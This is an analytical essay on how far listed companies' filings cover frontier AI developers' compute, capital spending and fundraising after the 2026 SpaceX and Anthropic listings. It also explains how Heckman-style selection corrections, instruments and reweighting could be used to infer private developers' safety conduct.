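- The laboratories at Google and Meta grow 2.6-fold, the one-year growth in world compute capacity reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November.
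- xAI has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Epoch's mid-2026 figure for what remained after SpaceX had rented part of its capacity to Anthropic.

Under these assumptions, w at the end of 2026 is 64%. That is 22 points higher than at the end of 2025, because reclassification adds about 30 points and growth subtracts about 7. Growth lowers coverage because OpenAI, the one developer still private, expands faster than the other four combined. If Google's and Meta's laboratories also quadrupled, w would be 70%. If instead OpenAI only tripled, w would be 71%. The second case may be more accurate, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year while Anthropic's was quadrupling. But a dollar buys more compute each year, so when spending triples, compute more than triples.

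The same thing seems to have happened in 2025, when none of the five changed status. Google and Meta's combined share fell from 46% to 42%, although the 2024 estimates are too uncertain to be sure of this. The listed share of ownership rose over nearly the same period, so an outsider who used ownership as a proxy for use would probably have got both the level and the trend wrong.

By ownership, the two listings hardly matter. SpaceX's chips add about 3 points to the 2025 figure, and Anthropic adds almost nothing.

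These shares also depend on who counts as a user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI itself uses. Assigning all of that compute to OpenAI would lower w after the listings from 72% to about 67%. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI labs, which Epoch leaves out because it doesn't know how much compute they use. Including them would raise w.

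A coverage share for the five frontier developers shouldn't be applied to AI as a whole. Epoch estimated that the world had between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents of AI compute running at the end of 2025, and that the five probably used less than half of it. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and other kinds of AI used the rest.

### Capital expenditure and capital raised

Capital expenditure (capex), which is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, is the easiest of these quantities to find in filings. In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion, by Epoch's count, and Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November. Amazon spent more than any of them.

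Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the hyperscalers' combined capex at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on course for $770 billion over the year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had put the expected total at nearly $700 billion. Epoch expected worldwide AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, so the hyperscalers' share would be about 70% to 77%.

This ratio is cruder than the compute figures. The numerator includes Amazon's warehouses and everything else the companies build, because they don't report AI spending separately, but it omits smaller listed companies. Some of the money also goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity, as Axios noted, so a year's capex is a poor guide to that year's compute.

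SpaceX's AI business had capex of $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). At that rate, SpaceX's listing moved about 7 percentage points of world AI capex from private to listed companies. Anthropic's listing moved very little because Anthropic mostly rents its compute.

Listed companies' filings covered none of the capital OpenAI and Anthropic had raised from investors until Anthropic went public. OpenAI had raised more than $180 billion by September 2026, and Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its offering, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus. After Anthropic listed, filings covered its $141 billion, or 44% of the combined total, and the $81.3 billion from the offering raised coverage to about 55%. The $81.3 billion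 slightly overstates the new money, because existing shareholders were selling a small part of the shares, about 3% of the initial block in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Even a record public offering may not be the largest fundraising of its year. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March, according to *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (Your AI Reference, 2026). Your AI Reference is a minor website, but its figure is consistent with OpenAI's total. Capital raised is also a bad measure for comparing developers of different kinds. Alphabet and Meta would account for little of it because they can fund AI from advertising revenue, yet they use two fifths of the five developers' compute.

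Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes Anthropic's first day of trading. If weighted by market value, the share covered by listed companies' filings would have jumped within hours that day, even though nobody's compute had changed.

### What listed companies' filings leave out

A coverage share of 72% includes all the compute of a listed company's laboratory, even if the company never reports on the laboratory. US accounting rules generally require a company to report results by segment, and define segments by how top management divides the business when reviewing performance and allocating money. A company therefore doesn't have to report its AI laboratory as a segment if it doesn't manage the laboratory as a separate business.

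Alphabet's 2025 segments were Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets, with no separate segment for DeepMind. The closest figure to DeepMind's costs is "Alphabet-level activities", a cost line outside the segments that rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025. Alphabet describes it as primarily shared AI research and development, but as Epoch points out, it also includes philanthropy, some legal and personnel costs, and certain fines. The cost of running Gemini models for business customers is in Google Cloud instead.

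Microsoft has three segments, Productivity and Business Processes, Intelligent Cloud, and More Personal Computing, and all of them sell AI products. Meta has two, Family of Apps and Reality Labs, and does not report its AI laboratory separately in either. Early in 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capex would go to its "core business" rather than to generative AI. This statement is not enough to calculate the laboratory's share of AI spending, because much of the core business's spending is unrelated to AI.

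SpaceX reports an AI segment, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". But Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that the segment combines xAI with the social network X, and that its revenue includes computing leases and the coding tool Cursor as well as Grok. EconoTimes noted that the filing did not identify its customers' industries. Revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter, but an outsider can't tell from that total how much xAI earned as a developer and how much SpaceX earned from leasing computing capacity.

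A stricter coverage share would count only companies that report their AI business separately. On the December 2025 figures, that share would have been zero before the listings and about 30% after them, with 19 points from Anthropic and 10 from SpaceX's mixed segment. This is well below 72%, but it suggests that outsiders learned more from the listings than the headline figure implies, because they added the first large American developers that report their AI business separately.

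**Off-balance-sheet data centers.** A technology company can get a data center without borrowing the money itself by setting up a separate entity, often called a special purpose vehicle, with outside investors. The vehicle borrows, frequently from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and the public bond market. It then buys the buildings or chips and leases them to the company. The company may not have to include the vehicle's debt in its own accounts, and its capex excludes the vehicle's purchases. A lease normally reaches the company's balance sheet only when the company can start using the asset. Until then, outsiders have to look for it in the notes to the accounts.

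Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions joint ownership of chips at some of xAI's data centers and at Hyperion, a site Meta is developing. For simplicity, Epoch assigns these chips to the technology company rather than applying strict legal criteria. Its ownership shares may therefore overstate what listed companies legally own. Those companies' reported capex, on the other hand, understates what they have caused others to build.

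Anthropic is moving in this direction too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cited June reports of an off-balance-sheet chip lease worth about $36 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, described a program, Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the sites and power and run the data centers while Anthropic leases the compute. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that the rent is $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. But the partners who build the sites may be private, in which case an outsider adding up listed companies' capex could miss the construction altogether.

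Some developers rent from private cloud companies that make no public filings. In *AI*, an analysis of a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus, Parekh (2026) named Nscale and Lambda among Anthropic's suppliers. Both were private at the start of 2026. When a private developer rents from a private cloud company, the chips may appear in public accounts only as part of Nvidia's sales. Epoch has no comprehensive breakdown of these smaller owners.

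The five-developer figures leave out Chinese developers. Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Including that compute would change w after the 2026 listings from 72% to 62% if private developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot had used all of it, or to 76% if listed developers such as Alibaba had. The uncertainty is larger than this range, because Epoch AI's count excludes smuggled chips and Chinese companies can rent compute abroad. Listing seems to make spending data easier to get. Epoch AI had enough data to break down spending, including compute, for only three AI companies, and two of them were the Hong Kong-listed MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai).

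### Counting the same chips twice

Suppose a listed cloud company buys $10 billion of chips and a private developer pays it $3 billion to use all of them for a year. Listed companies' coverage is 100% if measured by who owns the chips and zero if measured by who uses them. Adding the two payments gives $13 billion of AI spending and a coverage share of 77%, but this counts the same chips twice and measures neither ownership nor use.

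Long supply chains make double counting worse. Microsoft obtains some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, so the same chips can appear in the supplier's capital expenditure, Microsoft's rental costs and a developer's compute bill. A company can also be both a supplier and a customer. Google rents chips to Anthropic and has agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026.

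Anthropic's listing has increased the risk of double counting. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch's estimate, and part of that was rent to SpaceX. While Anthropic was private, the total for listed companies' spending included SpaceX's chips once, as capex. Adding Anthropic's filings counts them again as rent, so the total appears to grow even if nobody has bought more chips.

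The remedy is to count either by owner or by user throughout. A total for hardware should use owners' capex and ignore rent. A total for compute use should assign each chip to whoever runs models on it, as Epoch does when it subtracts the compute that Google and SpaceX rent to others.

### Coverage by measure and date

In the table, "E" marks an estimate and "S" marks a scenario based on assumed growth rates. Only the zeros are exact. The "after" column applies the developers' December 2026 status to the quantities on the date shown, except that capital raised also includes the money from Anthropic's offering.

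| Measure | Date of the quantities | w before SpaceX and Anthropic listed | w after both listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute by owner, world | Early 2024 | At least 63% (E) | – |
| Compute by owner, world | End of 2025 | At least 71% (E) | At least 74% (E) |
| Compute by user, five developers | End of 2024 | 46% (E) | 74% (E) |
| Compute by user, five developers | End of 2025 | 42%, range 33–52% (E) | 72%, range 64–78% (E) |
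| Compute by user, five developers | End of 2026 | 34–45% (S) | 64–71% (S) |
| Compute by user, counting only companies that report their AI business separately | End of 2025 | 0% | 30% (E) |
| AI capital expenditure, world | 2026 | 70–77% (E) | 77–84% (E) |
| Capital raised, OpenAI and Anthropic | November 2026 | 0% | 55% (E) |

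## The Heckman correction and why a dozen developers strain it

The residual method can't correct for selection in safety conduct, because there is no industry total to subtract from. The best-known alternative is the Heckman correction, which uses information about which firms are publicly listed to estimate how those firms differ from the rest. Economists usually apply it to hundreds or thousands of people or firms, but the AI industry has only about a dozen frontier developers.

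*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) applied the method to women's employment, where economists could see wages only for women who had jobs. Suppose that having children makes a woman less likely to take a job but has no effect on the wages employers offer her. Mothers who work will tend to be those with unusually good offers, so they would seem to earn more than other employed women, even though having children changed nobody's offer. Similarly, a developer that lists its shares despite strong reasons not to is probably unusual in some other way.

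### An outcome equation and a listing equation

Suppose the outsider wants to explain y, a developer's score for how thoroughly it tests its models. The outcome equation is

y = xβ + u

Here x stands for characteristics the outsider can observe, such as the developer's size and age, and β for their effects on the score. The error u is everything else that affects testing. It averages zero across all developers, and its standard deviation is σ.

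The listing equation is

s = zγ + v

A developer lists if its inclination to list, s, is above zero. An outsider can't see s, only whether the developer listed. The observable characteristics that affect listing are z, and their weights are γ. The error v covers unseen reasons for listing or staying private. Its standard deviation is set to 1 by convention, because only the sign of s matters, which makes the scale of s arbitrary.

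The selection bias comes from ρ, the correlation between u and v. If ρ is negative, developers that stay private for unseen reasons tend to test better than their characteristics would suggest. *The Heckman Sample Selection Model*, a set of university course notes, explains that if ρ is zero, an ordinary regression on the listed firms has no selection bias.

Heckman's simple estimator also requires u and v to follow a joint normal distribution. The average score among listed firms with given characteristics is then

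average y if listed = xβ + ρσλ, where λ = φ(zγ)/Φ(zγ)

Φ(zγ) is the probability that such a firm lists, the area under the standard bell curve to the left of zγ. φ(zγ) is the height of the curve at that point. The ratio λ = φ(zγ)/Φ(zγ) is called the inverse Mills ratio. It is close to zero for firms that were almost certain to list and large for firms that were unlikely to.

An ordinary regression on listed firms leaves out the term ρσλ and credits its effect to whichever characteristics happen to move with λ. This is the "specification error" of Heckman's title. The bias is the ordinary kind that comes from omitting a relevant variable, so a researcher who can estimate the variable can put it back. SAS's *The QLIM Procedure*, a software manual, sets out the two steps:

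1. Fit a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that uses the normal curve, to all firms, listed and private. This gives an estimate of γ, from which the researcher calculates λ for each listed firm.
2. Regress y on x and λ, using only the listed firms. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the estimate of β now applies to all firms.

For private firms, the probit requires z but not y. An outsider would have to know OpenAI's size and age, for example, but not how well it tests its models. The usual standard errors from the second regression are wrong because λ is an estimate, but most statistical packages adjust them. Researchers can also fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable.

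For the private firms, the matching formula is

average y if private = xβ − ρσφ(zγ)/(1 − Φ(zγ))

### The firms that stay private

For developers with the same observable characteristics, a correlation of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10 points give a ρσ of −5, and the averages then depend only on how likely such developers are to list.

| Probability of listing | λ | Listed firms, relative to the overall mean | Private firms, relative to the overall mean |
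| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −4.0 | +4.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −1.75 | +7.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | −0.5 | +10.3 |

As more firms list, the listed firms resemble the whole industry more closely, and the remaining private firms resemble it less. When four firms in five list, only a strong unseen reason will keep the fifth private, and with a correlation of −0.5, that reason tends to accompany unusually thorough testing. With a correlation of +0.5, the private firms would instead average 7 points below the mean.

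Both averages rise from the first row to the second, by 2.2 points for listed firms and 3.0 for private ones, although no firm has changed its testing. The firms that switch score about 2 points above the overall mean. They score higher than the firms already listed and lower than those that stay private, so their move raises both averages.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 the laboratories of the two listed developers used an average of 1.29 million H100-equivalents and the three private developers an average of 1.19 million, so the groups looked similar. Moving xAI and Anthropic to the listed group lowers its average to 1.10 million and leaves OpenAI, at 1.74 million, as the only private developer. These are raw averages with wide error ranges, not Heckman estimates, but OpenAI clearly differs more from the listed group than the three private developers did on average.

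The correction gives an average for private firms, which is a weak guide to any one of them. At a listing probability of 0.8, private firms average 7 points above the overall mean, but their scores have a standard deviation of about 9 points, so roughly 22% of them would score below the overall mean.

### The exclusion restriction and Bernstein's study of going public

The correction works much better with an exclusion restriction, which is a variable in z but not in x that affects whether a firm is observed but has no direct effect on the outcome. In theory the method can work without one, because λ is curved and x enters the regression linearly. But the curve is so slight that a straight line accounts for about 99% of the variation in λ for listing probabilities between 16% and 84%. If the same characteristics explain both listing and testing, the regression can barely separate selection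 from the ordinary effects of those characteristics.

Good exclusion restrictions are hard to find because most things that lead a firm to list, such as its size or need for cash, also affect how it behaves. Bernstein (2015) found one for *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, which compared innovative American firms that completed an IPO with firms that filed for one and then withdrew. Bernstein's instrument, a variable that shifts the decision for reasons unrelated to the outcome, was the return on the Nasdaq index in the two months after filing, when companies are marketing their shares. A falling market leads some firms to withdraw, but it is hard to see how two months of index returns would otherwise affect a firm's research over the next five years.

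Bernstein's working paper *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2011) covers 1,488 completed and 323 withdrawn initial public offerings from 1985 to 2003. On average, the Nasdaq rose 3% in the two months after they filed for firms that went public and fell 6% for firms that withdrew.

The working version also illustrates why the instrument is necessary; the numbers here are added to its example. Suppose that strong, middling and weak firms would score 9, 6 and 3 for innovation if they stayed private, and that going public lowers any firm's score by 2 points. Strong firms always complete their IPOs, weak firms never do, and middling firms do so only in a rising market. If the three types of firm are equally common, and rising and falling markets are too, the firms that go public average 6 and those that stay private average 4. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that going public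 raises a firm's score by 2 points.

Comparing markets instead of firms gives the right answer. Firms that file in a rising market average 4.67 and those that file in a falling market average 5.33, a difference of −0.67. The rising market leads an extra third of firms to list, so the effect per listing is −0.67 divided by a third, or −2.

In the published study, going public reduced the novelty of firms' innovations by about 40%, measured by citations to their patents. The number of patents did not change. In the working version, a simple comparison of the two groups had found almost no difference. Important inventors were more likely to leave after an IPO, and those who stayed produced less novel work. But the firms also hired new inventors and acquired other companies for their technology.

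The instrument held up reasonably well in tests. Bernstein found that Nasdaq returns after a firm had decided whether to list had no effect on its later innovation. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) noted that almost a third of the abandoned IPOs came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst, but the link between Nasdaq returns and listing was about as strong in the years before 2000. The estimate still applies only to firms whose decision to list depends on market swings, not to those that would list or stay private in any market.

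Private firms' patents are public, so Bernstein could compare firms that went public with firms that stayed private without a Heckman correction. But the result complicates applying the correction to AI developers. Heckman's model uses one outcome equation for both listed and private firms. If going public itself changes conduct, an equation fitted to listed developers predicts how a private developer would behave if it were listed, which may not be how it behaves now. Patent novelty is very different from safety testing, so the 40% figure doesn't carry over, but an effect of that size is too large to ignore.

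The effect of listing may also vary among developers. Bernstein found a smaller decline in novelty at firms whose chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that shareholder pressure partly caused it. If so, listing might change SpaceX, where Elon Musk controls the shareholder vote, less than it changes other developers.

### When selection changes from year to year

With data on the same firms over several years, a researcher can let the correction vary over time. The usual approach is to fit a separate probit for each year, which gives every firm a new λ, and to let the coefficient ρσ vary by year too. The λ term then captures changes in how likely firms are to list, and ρσ captures changes in what a researcher can infer about firms from their listing.

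The second kind of change can matter more. Carter Davis and colleagues found that listed firms' share of US capital had been stable since 1980, while the bias in their profit rates fell from about zero to −10 points. A correction that used one value of ρσ for the whole period would have missed most of that fall.

Panel data also allow firm effects, which give each firm its own constant. The regression then uses only changes within a firm, so permanent differences between listed and private firms drop out. This corrects for selection that depends only on fixed traits, such as a founder's dislike of publicity, but not if a firm lists because something about it has just changed. Bernstein distrusted before-and-after comparisons partly because firms may go public after a breakthrough, in which case their innovation would probably have fallen back anyway.

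### When nothing is known about the private firms

Heckman's probit requires some data on firms that didn't list, and Compustat, the database of listed companies' accounts, has none. Economists call a sample without such data truncated. *Investment-q sensitivity under endogenous truncation* (Cooper, Kim and Kim, 2023) develops a correction for truncated samples and tests it on a long-running question about corporate investment.

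In the standard theory, a firm's investment depends only on Tobin's q, roughly its market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. (This is unrelated to the earlier q, which stood for private firms' average.) Once a researcher controls for Tobin's q, the firm's cash flow should make no difference to investment. In data on listed firms it makes a large difference, which many economists have taken as a sign that firms struggle to raise outside money.

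Cooper and colleagues suspected selection bias. A firm with poor prospects will list only if it has some unseen reason to, such as an overconfident manager determined to grow, who will also invest too much. Listed firms with a low Tobin's q therefore invest more than low-q firms typically do, which makes investment look less sensitive to Tobin's q than it is. Because cash flow tends to be high when Tobin's q is high, the regression wrongly attributes part of the effect of Tobin's q to cash flow.

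Their correction starts from the fact that the bias depends only on z, the characteristics that affect listing. They write the equation for listed firms as

y = xβ + M(z) + error

where M(z) is the bias, in whatever form it takes. For each variable they then subtract its expected value among listed firms with the same z:

y − E(y|z) = (x − E(x|z))β + error

M(z) is the same for all firms with the same z, so it cancels. The researcher doesn't have to estimate it or assume that the errors are normal. The full version also removes firm and year effects.

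They applied this to 54,899 annual observations of US firms from 1971 to 2018, with eleven characteristics in z, including size, sales growth, productivity and debt. The table gives the estimated effects on investment, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tobin's q, all investment | 0.018 (0.001) | 0.073 (0.038) |
| Cash flow, all investment | 0.486 (0.020) | −0.083 (0.343) |
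| Tobin's q, tangible investment only | 0.013 (0.001) | 0.016 (0.004) |
| Cash flow, tangible investment only | 0.151 (0.012) | 0.033 (0.031) |

In the main results, the correction quadruples the estimated effect of Tobin's q and eliminates the effect of cash flow, as the theory predicts. But it also makes the estimates far less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected cash-flow effect runs from about −0.76 to 0.59, which includes the uncorrected figure of 0.486. The results for tangible investment, which the economists present as a robustness check, are arguably better evidence. The corrected cash-flow effect is small there and its interval excludes the uncorrected figure, although the effect of Tobin's q rises by only about a third.

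It is also unclear whether selection is strong enough to explain so much. The correlation between the two errors was 0.4 in the simulations that reproduced the bias. Cooper and colleagues estimated it at 0.01 in real data, using firms close to default as a stand-in for firms about to delist. The stand-in is crude, so this result doesn't refute their argument, but it gives it little support.

They also tracked the bias over time, measuring it as the gap between the uncorrected and corrected cash-flow effects. The bias shrank as the number of US listed companies rose towards its mid-1990s peak, and grew again as companies left the market.

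This method would suit AI in one respect, since private developers publish so little. But it estimates slopes, such as how strongly investment responds to cash flow. The subtraction that removes the bias also removes the average level, so the method could not estimate how much a typical private developer spends or how well it tests its models. It still assumes the relationship is the same in listed and private firms.

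### Criticisms of the correction, and replies

The normality assumption matters because the formula for λ comes entirely from the shape of the bell curve. If the true errors have another shape, the second regression adjusts for the wrong thing. Yamagata and Orme (2005), in *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem*, ran simulations in which λ was nearly a straight-line function of the other variables. In those simulations, a researcher using maximum likelihood could mistake non-normal errors for severe selection bias. One common test for selection also became unreliable, but the likelihood ratio test still worked well.

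Cooper and colleagues' approach is one answer because it doesn't assume a particular form for the bias, but such methods generally need more data. Toomet and Henningsen (2008) acknowledge more flexible methods but argue that Heckman's model still belongs in the standard toolkit. They use software examples to show what happens when the model lacks exclusion restrictions or is misspecified.

Economists have argued more about collinearity, the nearly linear relationship between λ and x. A missing or weak exclusion restriction makes it worse, because λ then contains little information that x doesn't. Standard errors become very large, and small changes to the data can move the estimates a long way. Puhani (2000) reviewed the simulation studies in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* and advised researchers to check for collinearity before choosing a method. Where there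 is none, maximum likelihood is better than the two-step version, though Puhani wrote in an earlier draft, *Foul or Fair?* (1997), that the two-step version still gives reasonable results. According to that draft, where collinearity is serious, an ordinary regression on the observed firms, with no selection correction, is the most robust of the simple options.

Leung and Yu (2000), in *Collinearity and two-step estimation of sample selection models*, replied that the literature contained several misconceptions about the problem's causes, and proposed remedies. The dispute mostly concerns samples with hundreds of observations or more, in which a researcher can at least measure how bad the collinearity is.

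### Ten developers and four listings

Of the fifteen developers in the table near the start, five listed long ago as software, retail or advertising companies. Their decisions are almost no evidence of why an AI developer would list today. That leaves ten that began 2026 private. Four have listed since, and the other six have not, assuming the five smaller ones are still private. One of the four, xAI, is a doubtful case because it listed as a small part of a rocket company.

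A probit on ten firms with four listings would be nearly useless. If all ten had the same chance of listing, four listings would be consistent with a true probability anywhere from 12% to 74% at the 95% confidence level. Even if the outsider knew that ρ was −0.5 and σ was 10, the private developers' average could still be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.2 points above the mean. In reality, the outsider would also have to estimate ρ and σ from the few listed developers whose testing anyone has scored.

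Adding explanatory variables makes the problem worse. With ten firms, it is easy to find a characteristic that all the listed firms have and none of the private ones do. The probit coefficient on that characteristic then has no finite estimate, because a larger value always fits better. Quarterly data help little, because four quarters would turn ten rows into forty but still include only four listings.

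The developers' decisions also depend on one another, whereas a standard probit treats them as independent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were preparing three of the largest listings ever within months of each other. They presumably hoped to sell shares to many of the same investors. One company's listing can bring another's forward or push it back.

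An instrument might make the correction workable in a larger sample, but Bernstein's, Nasdaq returns in the two months after filing, would fail here. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their draft filings only a week apart, so those returns were nearly the same for both and can't explain why Anthropic listed and OpenAI didn't. A confidential draft also lets a company wait for good conditions before it files publicly, which weakens the link between the market just after filing and the decision to list.

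The Nasdaq is also too closely tied to AI. Many of the largest AI developers are on it, so news about AI moves the index and changes how much money developers have for training and testing. Bernstein reduced this problem by comparing each patent with others from the same year and field, but there are too few frontier developers for a similar comparison. The developers' own decisions also move share prices. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13% on news of the possible delay.

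Other candidates have similar weaknesses.

| Possible instrument | Why it might affect listing | Why it might also affect conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nasdaq returns after filing | Shares are easier to sell in a rising market | AI news moves the index and developers' budgets together |
| Length of the SEC's review | A slow review postpones the listing | Companies with complicated or risky businesses may get more questions |
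| Age of early investors' funds | Older funds need to return cash to their backers | Impatient investors may also press for faster releases |
| Listing rules in the home country | Some exchanges admit unprofitable companies more readily | Countries also differ in how they regulate AI |

The length of the SEC's review seems the least bad of these, since some of the delay may come from staff workloads. But it would probably shift a listing by weeks or months, which is too short to show much about safety conduct.

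### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

With so few developers, their managers' statements about listing may be better evidence on ρ than any regression. OpenAI has said the most. In its June announcement, it mentioned "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", but it did not name them and called the choice "a complicated set of tradeoffs".

Later that month, Dina reported that Sam Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation and had rejected an earlier debut at a lower price. In September, Altman cited safety instead, telling Fortune, "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He described the safety and alignment work ahead and said he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman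 says*).

Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, noted that 2027 had been the likely listing date for months while the stated reason shifted between valuation, readiness and safety. Stan added that this shift doesn't make the safety explanation untrue. Several reasons could hold at once, and a chief executive has an obvious interest in giving the most creditable one.

If either of OpenAI's statements is sincere, its decision about listing is related to how it wants to behave, so the outsider can't assume that ρ is zero. The sign of ρ is much harder to determine. If OpenAI is staying private to spend time on safety work that shareholders might resent, ρ is negative for safety conduct, and OpenAI is more careful than a similar listed developer. But the things that are "easier as a private company" might instead be risky projects that OpenAI would rather not describe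 in a prospectus, in which case ρ is positive and OpenAI is less careful. If OpenAI is only holding out for a better price, that would suggest ρ is near zero.

Anthropic's decision to go public makes a simple link between caution and staying private harder to believe. Berkowitz and Phifer noted that on the day Altman's interview came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI development needed to slow down. Anthropic went public about two months later. The leaders of both developers expressed serious concern about safety, but the companies made opposite decisions about listing.

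The sign of ρ is easier to guess for spending. Only a developer with plenty of private money, such as OpenAI, can afford to turn down a public offering, and the same money lets it buy more compute. Staying private and spending heavily would then go together, making ρ negative for financial and compute conduct, as OpenAI's high compute use also suggests. An outsider would therefore need a separate ρ for each kind of conduct, and each might change within a few months if OpenAI's true reasons for staying private changed.

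### Uses that survive a small sample

The formula is still useful when its values are assumed rather than estimated. In the worked example, at a listing probability of 0.8, private developers differ from the overall mean by −14ρ points. They are 1.4 points above it if the correlation ρ is −0.1 and 4.2 points below it if ρ is +0.3. An outsider who claims that OpenAI tests about as well as its listed rivals can at least state how strong the correlation would have to be to overturn the claim. This leads to the bounds in the next section.

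A researcher could also take the listing equation from a larger group, such as the 1,811 innovative firms in Bernstein's sample, and use it to calculate λ for AI developers. This avoids fitting a probit to ten firms. But very few companies in that sample could have raised $122 billion privately, as OpenAI did in March, so the equation would probably be least accurate for the developer that outsiders most want to know about.

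It may be more productive to copy how Bernstein measured outcomes. Bernstein used patents, which outsiders can see whether or not a firm is listed. If independent evaluators scored every frontier developer's testing in the same way, outsiders could compare listed and private developers directly, and private developers' lack of a prospectus would matter much less. The evaluators would need access that didn't depend on each developer's consent, or the developers that agreed to take part would be a selected sample too.

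## Weighting, bounds and sensitivity analysis

Until independent evaluators score every frontier developer, outsiders have to combine what they know about publicly listed developers with an assumption about the private ones. The Heckman correction requires a strong assumption and many firms. Other methods need weaker assumptions or fewer firms, but their estimates are usually less precise.

### Weighting listed firms to resemble the industry

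Post-stratification is the simplest way to correct an unrepresentative sample. A researcher sorts firms into cells, for example by sector and size, and looks up each cell's share of all firms in official statistics. Every firm in the sample then gets a weight:

weight = cell's share of all firms / cell's share of the sample

Suppose small firms make up 60% of an industry but 20% of the sample. Each small firm gets a weight of 3 and each large one a weight of 0.5. If the small firms average 30 on some score and the large ones 70, weighting lowers the estimated industry average from 62 to 46. The weighted estimate is correct only if the sampled firms in each size group resemble the unsampled firms in that group.

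In *How to Construct Nationally Representative Firm-Level Data from the Orbis Global Database*, Kalemli-Özcan, Sørensen and colleagues (2024) tried to get a representative sample from the start. They assembled data for European countries from Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts that includes many private firms, and compared the data's coverage and mix of firm sizes with official statistics. They found that the trend in an industry's concentration depends on which firms are in the sample.

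Careful data collection works when the records exist. Many European countries require private companies to file accounts, so a thorough search can find firms that would otherwise be missed, but no search can find accounts that OpenAI hasn't published.

In *Benchmark-Guided Sample Construction from Non-Probability Firm Databases*, Sarpietro and Sonno (2026) studied what to do when an Orbis extract is still distorted. They report that Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues consider reweighting unnecessary for data assembled their way, and warn that improvised weights can add errors. Sarpietro and Sonno's own extract, a single download, covered 52,650 Italian manufacturing firms with at least ten employees in 2022, or 78% of the official number. It overstated turnover per employee by 14.0% on average across cells, with each cell weighted by its official number of firms.

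Post-stratification could not reduce the error, which stayed at 14.0%, because the measure already gave every cell its correct weight. The error came from within the cells, where the firms in Orbis had higher turnover per employee than the official averages.

Sarpietro and Sonno's alternative is to select a subset of the firms:

1. Sort the firms into cells by sector and size, and set a target number for each cell in proportion to the official count. The targets added up to about 3,000 firms.
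2. In each cell, draw groups of firms at random, favouring those with more complete accounts. Accept the first group whose average employment, turnover per employee and value added per employee are all within 10% of the official averages. If thousands of draws fail, widen the band in stages, up to 90%.
3. Use post-stratification weights to correct any remaining imbalance between cells.

This cut the error from 14.0% to 4.9%, averaged over 20 runs. For the national ratio of turnover to employment, it cut the error from 6.8% to 2.0%. Calibration, a rival method, keeps all the firms and reweights them to match the same official averages. Its error was lower on the first measure (1.8%) but higher on the second (5.0%).

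The improvement in turnover per employee is not very surprising, since the algorithm selects firms partly to match it. A harder test is whether the method also corrects variables it doesn't target. It lowered estimated profits per employee by 9.1%, in the expected direction, but there was no official figure to check this against.

With finer sectors, calibration failed in 165 of 227 cells. Subset selection still found acceptable groups in nearly all of them, but it changed the error in the national ratio from a 0.9% overstatement to a 9.1% understatement. The largest firms dominate that ratio, and the method had selected only a few of them. It may have the same problem with AI, where a few developers account for most of the spending and compute.

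### When a private developer has no listed counterpart

Weighting cannot correct for a cell that contains private firms but no listed ones, because the cell's share of the sample is zero. In practice the researcher drops the cell, and the estimate then describes the industry without it. In the Italian study, the two smallest size classes of printing firms dropped out because their official averages were missing. Printing firms were 2.2% of the population but only 0.3% of the selected sample.

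An outsider could put OpenAI in a cell with Anthropic because neither has an older business to pay for its models. Anthropic would then be the only company representing OpenAI. But the two made opposite decisions about listing in 2026, and their reasons may be related to how they behave.

Broader weighting cells don't solve the problem, because an average whose weights are positive and add up to one must lie between the lowest and highest values in the sample. On Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, OpenAI used more compute than any of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory or xAI, so no weighted average of those four can equal OpenAI's figure.

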